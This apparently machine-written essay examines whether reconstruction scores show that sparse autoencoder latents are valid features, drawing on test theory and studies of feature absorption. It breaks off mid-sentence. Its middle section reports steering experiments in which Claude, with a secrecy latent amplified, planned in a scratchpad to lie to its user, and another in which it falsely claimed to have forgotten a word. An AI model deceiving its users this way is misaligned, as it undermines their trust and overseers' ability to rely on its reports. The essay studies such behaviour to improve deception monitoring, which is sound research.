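# Reconstruction Fidelity and Construct Validity of Sparse Autoencoder Features

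## Background: feature dictionaries, reliability and validity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Researchers then name these parts, for example "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the interest comes from safety, because a developer could watch for deception if some part of a model's activity dependably marked it. In a prominent demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found parts that respond to famous people, cities, bugs in code, flattery and secrecy.

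A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a model's activations, so the accuracy of its reconstruction is the easiest thing to measure about it. Researchers often take a good reconstruction score as a sign that the SAE's features are real units of the model. The features are named later, by a separate process, and whether the score supports those names is a measurement problem. Psychologists have long had terms for this kind of problem, because they also attach names such as "anxiety" and "intelligence" to numbers and have to defend them. A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when someone repeats it and changes only conditions that should not affect the result. It has construct validity to the degree that evidence and theory support interpreting it as a measure of the thing named.

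### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. Interpreting individual neurons has mostly disappointed researchers because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues found the same when they examined 50 random neurons by hand.

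The usual explanation is superposition. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network stores a meaningful concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but when n is large it has room for vastly more at nearly right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks exploit that room and hold many more concepts than they have dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as a sum:

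x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation vector, each f is the direction of one underlying feature, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the strengths a are zero on any given token.

A toy case shows why that last condition matters. Suppose three features are represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. We find which features are present in x by projecting x onto each direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the projections are 2, −1 and −1, which become 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths. If the first and second are both present with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features come out at half their true strength. So three features fit into two dimensions provided they seldom occur together.

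Nobody has shown that the linear hypothesis holds throughout large models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) treats it as an open question. In the paper's experiments on natural text, changes in the set of active SAE units did not match changes in meaning as people judge it.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE is an attempt to undo the sum, that is, to recover the directions and strengths from x alone. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and passes the result through a function that leaves most entries at zero:

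z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output z is the sparse code, and each of its entries is the activation of one latent. A latent "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. Latents far outnumber dimensions. For example, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension.

The second half, the decoder, is the dictionary proper. It holds one learned direction d for each latent and rebuilds the activation vector from them:

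x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts both halves together to lower a loss, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy x perfectly by giving each entry one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values, but we would learn nothing from it. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every d, without changing the reconstruction.

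The penalty also makes activations too low. For a single feature of strength 2, (2 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, so the activation is λ/2 below the true strength. Several newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes it, learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly. L0 denotes the average number of active latents per token.

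Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

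Templeton and colleagues call every unit of the SAE a "feature", whereas *Beyond a Bag of Features* calls the learned direction a latent and reserves "feature" for a concept that the model really operates on. The stricter usage is better because it leaves open whether a latent, which exists as soon as training ends, is a meaningful unit of the model. Calling it a feature claims that it is, and that claim needs an argument.

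### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label an SAE's latents. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record the latent's activation on every token, and read the passages where it activates most strongly. Templeton and colleagues print examples from the top 20. For one latent in the 34-million-latent SAE, essentially all the strongest passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which gives the latent its label. People cannot read such lists for millions of latents, so language models now do much of the labelling. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, wrote explanations for randomly chosen latents and then used them to predict the latents' activations on text it had not seen.

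The researchers compare the resulting label to a variable name in a computer program. The comparison is apt in a way they may not have intended, because a good variable name helps the reader follow the program, but changing the name doesn't change what the program does.

Two latents from that study are close enough to "deception" that a hurried labeller could give either one that label. The top passages for the first, labelled "treacherous turns", describe an acquirer who owns everything once the deal closes, platforms that bring in ads after they have achieved dominance, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. Those for the second, labelled "secrecy or discreetness", describe black-ops units, secret court orders, and a man who might have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. The passages are about human affairs and come mostly from forums and film dialogue.

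### Three claims under one label

Suppose a researcher labels a latent "deception", and its top-activating passages are full of liars. The label might mean that the latent detects deception in text, firing only when someone in the passage is deceiving someone else. It might mean that the model itself represents deception along this direction, rather than something that merely accompanies deception in the training text. Or it might mean that the model uses that representation to produce its output. These readings are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

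Detection compares activations with passages, and a latent can do well at it for the wrong reason. Liars in film dialogue whisper, so a latent for whispering would look like a deception latent on most of the text that anyone checks. Researchers can distinguish such candidates by testing the latent on text where only one of the concepts is present. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python, and it did not fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it was not a typo detector. It did fire on division by zero, and they settled on the interpretation "code error". *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics network, makes this kind of check a separate step in its protocol.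 After a latent shows an association with a concept on held-out data, the researchers check that it is not tracking a correlated nuisance variable.

Representation differs from detection in what it is about, as well as in how hard it is to show. A detection claim, such as "Someone in this passage is lying", describes a text, while a representation claim, such as "The answer the model is giving is false, and the model has the means to know it", describes the model's processing. Safety teams mostly want the second kind of claim, but a list of the passages that most activate a feature is evidence about the first. For example, a novel about a con artist should activate a feature that detects deceit in text, but not one that marks the model's own deceit. Templeton and colleagues warn against conflating the two when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually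 lying.

Scaling Monosemanticity states that its code-error tests showed only that the latent responds to bugs. To learn whether it also affects behaviour, the researchers used steering, which here means fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. With the code-error latent set high, Claude invented an error message for a program without bugs. With it set to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted what a faulty program would have printed without the bug. Strong activation, however, is a poor guide to influence. The researchers also tried ablation, which removes a latent's contribution, on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but one case is enough to show that the most active latents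 need not be the most influential.

When the researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that Claude's output can depend on the latent, but not that its ordinary untruths depend on it. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of its design cannot do, and Claude replied that it had. There they noticed a different latent, one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Raising it made Claude reveal the word and admit that it could not forget.

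A model cannot use a representation that it lacks, so good evidence of use is also evidence of representation. Evidence of detection establishes neither.

### Reliability in classical test theory

In the language of psychological testing, a latent's activation corresponds to a test score, a passage of text to a person taking the test, and the latent's label to the test's title.

The standard theory of such scores goes back to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 worked out how errors of observation weaken correlations. Novick (1965), in *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, later derived the whole theory from a few assumptions about sampling. Its basic equation splits an observed score into a true score and an error:

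X = T + E

A textbook chapter, *Classical Test Theory*, gives the example of a student who takes six equivalent versions of an exam and scores 74, 78, 75, 81, 76 and 73. The average is about 76.2, so the best estimate of the error in the score of 81 is +4.8. Over many more versions, the average would settle at a value called the true score, T, although the word "true" is misleading. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that a true score is only the expected value of the observed score over repetitions and should not be confused with the quality the test is meant to measure. If every version of the exam is five points too generous, T is five points too high, and repeating the exam will not reveal the error.

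On this definition errors average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores, so across a group of people the variances add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the variance that belongs to true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

No one can observe T or E separately, so psychologists estimate reliability from repeated measurements. They call two forms of a test parallel if both give each person the same true score, with independent errors of equal variance. The covariance of the two forms is then var(T), because every term containing an error is zero, and their correlation is var(T)/var(X), which is the reliability. Psychologists can estimate this correlation by giving both forms to the same group. Alternatively, they give one form twice, some time apart, and report the test-retest correlation.

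The two procedures can disagree because a retest picks up day-to-day changes, while parallel forms taken on the same day pick up differences due to the choice of questions. Lee and Harris hold that no choice of repetition is correct in general. The investigator has to decide which conditions should not matter and then vary those. It is easy to choose badly with an SAE. Running the same text through the same model and SAE twice gives identical activations, apart from rounding, so the reliability is 1 but uninformative. A useful repetition would change, for example, the random starting point of training or the sample of text.

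Reliability also limits what a score can correlate with. Let Y be any other variable whose errors have nothing to do with the errors in X. Then only the true part of X can covary with Y, and a line of algebra gives

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability(X)

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correlation between a measure X and another variable Y cannot exceed the square root of X's reliability. A measure with reliability 0.49 can correlate at most 0.70 with any other variable, even a perfect measure of the concept it is meant to capture.

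When both variables contain error, the observed correlation shrinks on both sides. Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses this by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a deception latent's activations on a set of passages correlate 0.42 with people's ratings of how deceptive the passages are. Suppose also that the activations have reliability 0.49 (from matching latents in two separately trained SAEs, for instance) and the ratings 0.81. The square roots are 0.7 and 0.9, and

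0.42 / (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.42 / 0.63 = 0.67

The denominator, 0.63, is the highest correlation that could have appeared with measures this noisy, even if the latent and the raters tracked exactly the same thing. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives a simulated example in which two tests with these same reliabilities, both built from a single underlying factor, correlate 0.63. The observed 0.42 is two thirds of that maximum. Its shortfall from 1 is partly noise and partly a real difference between what activates the latent and what people call deception.

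Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's cautions that the correction does not improve the measures themselves and that a corrected correlation is no substitute for better measurement. The correction can distinguish a correlation that is low because of measurement error from one that is low because the two things are only weakly related. It also assumes that the errors are independent, and this assumption can fail if one language model both writes the labels and rates the passages, because its mistakes can affect both sets of scores and inflate the correlation. Psychologists call this kind of agreement method variance, and they use the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that crosses several concepts with several methods, to detect it.

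### Construct validity

A mathematics test can be highly reliable and still measure mostly reading. Suppose its questions are wordy and a class's scores have a variance of 100, of which 60 comes from differences in reading skill, 21 from differences in mathematical skill and 19 from chance, with the three unrelated to one another. Reading skill is as stable as mathematical skill, so its variance counts as true-score variance and the reliability is (60 + 21)/100 = 0.81. By the rule above, scores with this reliability could correlate as high as 0.90 with mathematical skill, but these correlate only √0.21, or about 0.46. Giving the test again will not reveal the problem, because the pupils who read badly will do badly again. Lee and Harris say that systematic bias in general can lower validity without changing reliability, and that any variance from bias that enters a reliability coefficient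 raises the coefficient.

The mathematics test lacks construct validity. The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as an attribute that the investigator postulates and assumes to be reflected in test performance. Construct validity is at issue whenever someone interprets a score as a measure of such an attribute and no single outside criterion is good enough to settle whether the interpretation is right. The 1999 edition of the testing profession's *Standards*, quoted by Lane (2023) in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations that a proposed use of the scores requires. On both accounts, validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same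 scores can support one interpretation but not another.

Cronbach and Meehl use an invented test, X, to show how evidence for an interpretation accumulates. X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology examination. This correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. The anxiety interpretation gains support from X's correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. X's near-zero correlations with social class and vocational aims support it just as much, because a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

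Cronbach and Meehl wanted to estimate how valid a test is, rather than simply call it valid or invalid. Suppose a proposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, about 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share is therefore estimated to lie in a wide range, from 36% to 84%.

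The same reasoning applies to the deception latent. If the label is right, the latent should fire on both forged invoices and polite lies, which share few words. It should not fire on sealed ballots or anonymous gifts, which are secret but deceive nobody. The secrecy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would fail this test if it were labeled "deception", because its top passages include one about a pseudonymous benefactor, but it may well pass a similar test for "secrecy". Philosophers still disagree about what validity is, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. The working definition is still enough to show that a label needs this kind of evidence.

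*Validity in Psychological Tests*, a textbook chapter, cites a review of published practice by Flake and colleagues, who found that researchers often offered reliability as their only evidence of construct validity. This is probably largely because reliability is easier to compute.

### Reconstruction fidelity as goodness of fit

Reconstruction fidelity, the closeness of x̂ to x, takes even less extra computation to measure, since training already computes it. It is not a form of reliability, because it does not compare repeated measurements, or of validity, because it does not involve concepts. If an SAE's labels were shuffled at random, so that a latent for railway timetables was labeled "deception", the reconstruction error would not change.

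The closest analogue of reconstruction fidelity in psychology is the proportion of variance explained in factor analysis, a technique that summarises scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. That proportion measures goodness of fit, or how much of the data the summary reproduces. With two or more factors, an analyst can rotate the axes to get a different set of factors, which would naturally be given different names but explain exactly as much variance. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the fit which set is right. Cronbach and Meehl were willing to treat factors as a convenient frame of reference, but they thought that calling them "real dimensions" of personality added surplus meaning and carried a substantial burden of proof.

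On artificial data, SAEs can reconstruct activations well while recovering few of the true directions. Defenders of SAEs can argue that sparsity, a constraint factor analysis lacked, makes this less likely. An arbitrary rotation usually spoils a sparse code, and with only a few latents available for each token, wrong directions might be expected to visibly damage the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues tested that expectation on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions.

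## What reconstruction fidelity establishes

An SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss nine directions in ten. This seems paradoxical only if we assume that an SAE must find the right directions to fit the data well. Korznikov and colleagues describe that assumption as an implicit premise of SAE evaluation. To see where this reasonable assumption fails, we need to know what the fidelity scores compute.

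### The scores

The most common score compares the activation vectors themselves:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E stands for an average over many tokens. The denominator is the squared error we would get by guessing the average activation vector for every input. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means that the SAE does no better than that guess, and a bad enough SAE scores below 0. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report the ratio itself and call it normalised mean squared error. A normalised error of 0.15 is an explained variance of 0.85.

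Explained variance counts an error of a given size equally in every direction, whether or not the model's later layers use that direction. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the model. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, let the remaining layers run as usual, and examine the predictions. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) Write L for the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE for the loss after the splice, and L_zero for the loss when a vector of zeros takes the place of x. Then

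loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of predictions directly. If the untouched model gives token t the probability P(t) and the spliced model gives it Q(t), then

KL = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and researchers average the result over positions in the text. KL can register changes that cross-entropy misses, because cross-entropy depends on only one token per position. Suppose P gives three candidate tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while Q gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the loss is exactly the same for both, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 nats.

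### Why 98% can be a poor score

Loss recovered depends heavily on L_zero. SAE researchers mostly take x from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and zeroing it severely damages the model's predictions. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.0 nats and zeroing raises this to 12.0. An SAE with a spliced loss of 2.2 then recovers (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2) = 98%. An SAE with a spliced loss of 3.0 would still recover 90%, although the probability the model gives the correct token would fall, on a geometric average, to 37% of its original value.

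Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. By the formula above, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought it more natural to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Inserting the SAE therefore removed the benefit of nine tenths of that compute. Both figures are correct. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a gap of a few tenths of a nat can correspond to a tenfold difference in compute. The compute figure is harder to obtain, since it requires a family of comparable models of different sizes, but it is much more informative.

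### The argument from reconstruction to true features

None of these formulas mentions true features. Getting from a score to a claim about them takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's activations are sparse sums of true features.
2. The SAE rebuilds the activations with few active latents.
3. Only the dictionary of true features could rebuild them with so few.
4. Therefore, the SAE's latents are the true features.

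Premise 1 combines the linear representation hypothesis with superposition, and it remains an open question for large models. Fidelity and L0 measure how well Premise 2 holds, which in practice is only approximately. Premise 3 is a claim about every dictionary that was not trained, so a fidelity score for one SAE is no evidence for it.

As stated, premise 3 is false. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every direction, and that it would have no structure. In a plane, 360 latents at intervals of one degree almost achieve this. No vector is more than half a degree from the nearest latent, so the reconstruction loses less than 0.01% of the squared length. In 2,304 dimensions this would take an astronomical number of latents, so a defender of the argument can fairly restrict premise 3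 to dictionaries of limited size. (For a related reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the errors of SAEs with different numbers of latents.) The restricted premise is still false, because a wrong dictionary can be exactly as small as the right one.

### A parent feature and its child

Take two features at right angles, a parent p and a child c, each a direction of length 1. The child fires only when the parent does, in half of the parent's occurrences, and both always fire with strength 1. Whenever the parent occurs, then, the activation vector is either p or p + c, equally often. Compare the codes that two dictionaries give to these inputs:

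| | Dictionary {p, c} | Dictionary {p, (p + c)/√2} |
|---|---|---|
| Code for p | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Code for p + c | 1, 1 | 0, √2 |
| Average L0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average sum of activations | 1.5 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every input exactly, so each has an explained variance of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. They differ only in sparsity, and the wrong dictionary is sparser, whether we count active latents or sum their activations as the ReLU SAE's penalty does. A ReLU encoder can compute the wrong dictionary's codes, shown in the last column, since ReLU((p − c)·x) equals 1 on p and 0 on p + c, while ReLU(√2 c·x) equals 0 on p and √2 on p + c.

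The first latent of the wrong dictionary still points exactly along p, and every passage that activates it contains the parent, so anyone reading those passages would name it after the parent. But the latent is zero on half of the parent's occurrences. If p were deception and c were forgery, the "deception" latent would be off whenever somebody forged an invoice, and no fidelity score would reveal the error.

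The wrong dictionary can reconstruct the input exactly even when the parent and child don't fire with equal strength, as they do in the example. If the parent fires with strength a and the child with strength b, where a is at least as large as b, the wrong dictionary's activations are a − b and √2 b. When a exceeds b, the parent latent now fires when the child is present, but with strength a − b instead of a. Two latents are then active, just as with the right dictionary, so L0 no longer distinguishes the two dictionaries. But the wrong dictionary's activations sum to about a + 0.41b, compared with a + b for the right one, so a penalty on the sum still selects the wrong dictionary.

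Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and showed that ordinary training produces it. They generated data from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature fired only when the first did, keeping its overall rate at 5% and everything else the same. In the SAE trained on this data, the first latent no longer fired when the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction was a sum of the two features. The SAE still perfectly recovered the two features that fired independently. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and reported finding it in every language-model SAE they tested.

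### The reply from theory

There is a rigorous version of premise 3, and defenders of SAEs can appeal to it. Write the true dictionary as a matrix A with one column per feature, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. A satisfies the spark condition at level k if different k-sparse codes always give different activation vectors:

Af = Af′ implies f = f′, for all k-sparse f and f′

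The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the condition holds exactly when any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, satisfy it for k = 1 because no two are parallel, but fail it for k = 2 because the first two add up to the negative of the third.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this condition guarantees uniqueness when there is enough suitable data. Any dictionary with the same number of columns as A that rebuilds the data exactly from k-sparse codes must then contain the same directions as A, up to order and scale.

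For k = 1, the proof assumes that the data contain each feature once, on its own. An alternative dictionary must reconstruct each of these samples with one latent, so every true direction is a multiple of some alternative direction. Two true directions cannot be multiples of the same alternative direction, because the spark condition rules out parallel true directions. The true and alternative directions therefore correspond one to one. For larger k, the features never need to appear alone. Enough samples with the same k active features determine the subspace those features span, and two such subspaces with only one feature in common intersect in the line along that feature's direction.

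Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can recover the same features every time. TopK makes the codes k-sparse by construction, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property, which they prove implies it. The property holds if decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the original code. They then ran a small test that suits the theorem, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty.

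Real activations may violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, which no SAE on a language model achieves. It also requires a dictionary of the right size, which is unknown. When Song and colleagues used 80 latents for 800 true features, the average cosine fell to 0.75. When they also made some groups of features more frequent than others, the frequent groups got a disproportionate share of the latents. By their fitted formula, a group ten times as frequent as another gets about 25 times as many latents.

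The assumption about data is even more demanding. Hillar and Sommer's version of the theorem for randomly drawn codes assumes k + 1 samples from every possible combination of k features. That is 4 × 560 = 2,240 samples for the small test just described, where Song and colleagues had 50,000, but about 10⁵³ for 3,200 features with 20 active at a time. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer samples may be enough. However, no amount of text will supply combinations that never occur, such as a child feature active without its parent.

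With k = 1, the parent and child inputs p and p + c have a unique 1-sparse explanation, but it is the wrong dictionary, {p, (p + c)/√2}. This dictionary has one active latent per input and no reconstruction error, and decoding and re-encoding leaves its codes unchanged, so it meets every requirement that Song and colleagues place on the SAE. The theorem guarantees reliability, meaning that successful SAEs will agree with one another, but they will agree on the true features only if the true codes are themselves k-sparse for the k in use.

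### Recovery when the directions are known

Experiments on artificial data can partly show how much these violations matter. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the features fired independently, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features and a target L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity, which nobody can arrange for a real model.

In the easier version of the experiment, where all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. It did so even though more than 40% of samples had over 20 active features, which violated the theorem's conditions, so those conditions are evidently stricter than necessary. This is the best evidence in the defender's favour. But on the same data, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka all explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost none of the features. (Matryoshka trains a nested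 series of dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own.) For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In the more realistic version, the firing probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000. Here the SAEs reached the 71% fit but missed nine in ten of the directions, except for TopK, which recovered 43% of the features. Nearly all the features that any design recovered were among the most frequent. The long tail of rare features accounts for much of the gap between fit and recovery. The researchers spread the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings. An SAE can therefore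 get most of the way to 71% by learning a small minority of the features, and make up the rest with directions that don't match any one feature. Explained variance was the same for TopK as for the SAEs that recovered a fifth as many features, so it was no help in choosing between them.

A defender could fairly object that 71% is too low to satisfy premise 2, and that zero error might have forced the three failing designs onto the right directions. But the same objection applies to real SAEs. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B explained 85%, and versions whose decoder directions they held close to random starting values still explained 79%. If only near-perfect reconstruction supports the inference to true features, almost nobody can currently justify making it.

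### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

In the parent–child example, the two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, but the wrong one is sparser, so optimizing for sparsity favors it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a worse case, in which the wrong dictionary can have the lower reconstruction error if the SAE has fewer active latents than the data have active features.

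A sparse autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct its inputs more accurately by mixing features than by representing them separately. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal features, each with strength 1 when it fires, and only one latent can be active per input. Suppose also that f₁ fires alone on 20% of inputs, f₂ fires alone on 20%, both fire on 30%, and neither fires on the rest. The correct dictionary, {f₁, f₂}, omits one feature whenever both fire, giving a squared error of 1 on 30% of inputs, or 0.30 on average. Replacing f₁ with the mixture (f₁ + f₂)/√2 makes the reconstruction exact when both fire and leaves an error only when f₁ fires alone. That squared error is 0.5 on 20% of inputs, so the average falls by two thirds, to 0.10.

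Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the allowed L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts from it will move away. They checked this in a small model with a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, and its latents drifted into mixtures of correlated features.

They also ran a larger test with 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the mean squared error was 2.73. An SAE built by hand from the true directions, with the same limit of 5, had a higher error of 4.88. An L0 of 18 also damaged some latents but left many intact. Setting L0 too low is the worse mistake, and the more tempting one, because sparse codes are easier to read.

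The result undermines a standard method of comparing SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Such a plot would count against even a perfect training method at every L0 below the true value.

For a language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a rough indicator, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average should be low when there is little mixing. In the researchers' artificial data, it is lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises steeply once L0 falls below about 200, and probes on the latents also work best near that point. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 under 100. The researchers acknowledge that the indicator's curve can be flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out an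 L0 that is far too low than for finding the right one.

### Whether fidelity tracks recovery across designs

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether fidelity is a decent guide on the whole, even if it misleads in particular constructions. It uses artificial data with more of the complications of language. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more frequent than others, and some tend to fire together. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, since SAEs on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to find.

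The researchers trained five designs at a range of L0 values, with five random seeds for each setting. They measured recovery by the average cosine between decoder directions and true directions after one-to-one matching, and by how well the firing of each latent detects its closest true feature. They scored detection by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery, with an F1 that peaked at about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between on both explained variance and recovery. The plain ReLU design did badly on every measure in a variant with deeper trees, so low fidelity does not imply good recovery.

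Reconstruction fidelity can rise while feature recovery falls. In a further experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed, which increased the overlap between feature directions. Explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose while both measures of recovery fell. This is probably because choosing latents one by one gives the encoder enough flexibility to fit the accidental overlaps between features. Simple supervised classifiers trained on the 4,096 most frequent features detected them with an average F1 of 0.97, so the benchmark's activations did contain the information needed to find those features.

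Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, because they think a design that fails when the features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is plausible but not certain, since artificial data can be harder than real data in some respects. They estimate that directions in SynthSAEBench interfere with one another more than trillions of features would in a model as wide as today's large ones. The ranking of designs also depends on the data. Matryoshka had the best recovery on SynthSAEBench but was among the three failures in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, where the features had no hierarchy for it to use. However, choosing the dictionary with the highest explained variance would not have found the best one in either experiment.

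### What a fidelity score does license

Fidelity is a property of the whole dictionary and supports substantive claims at that level. If the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions is close to zero on some body of text, then x̂ keeps enough information for the later layers to predict that text almost as they would from the original activations. The dictionaries {p, c} and {p, (p + c)/√2} produce the same x̂, so they support this conclusion equally.

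A poor reconstruction score shows that the dictionary is incomplete, but it does not show that the latents in the dictionary are invalid. For example, an SAE with a single latent exactly aligned with one true feature would explain almost none of the variance.

Fidelity also tells us how much an account in terms of latents leaves out. Every activation vector splits into two parts,

x = x̂ + e

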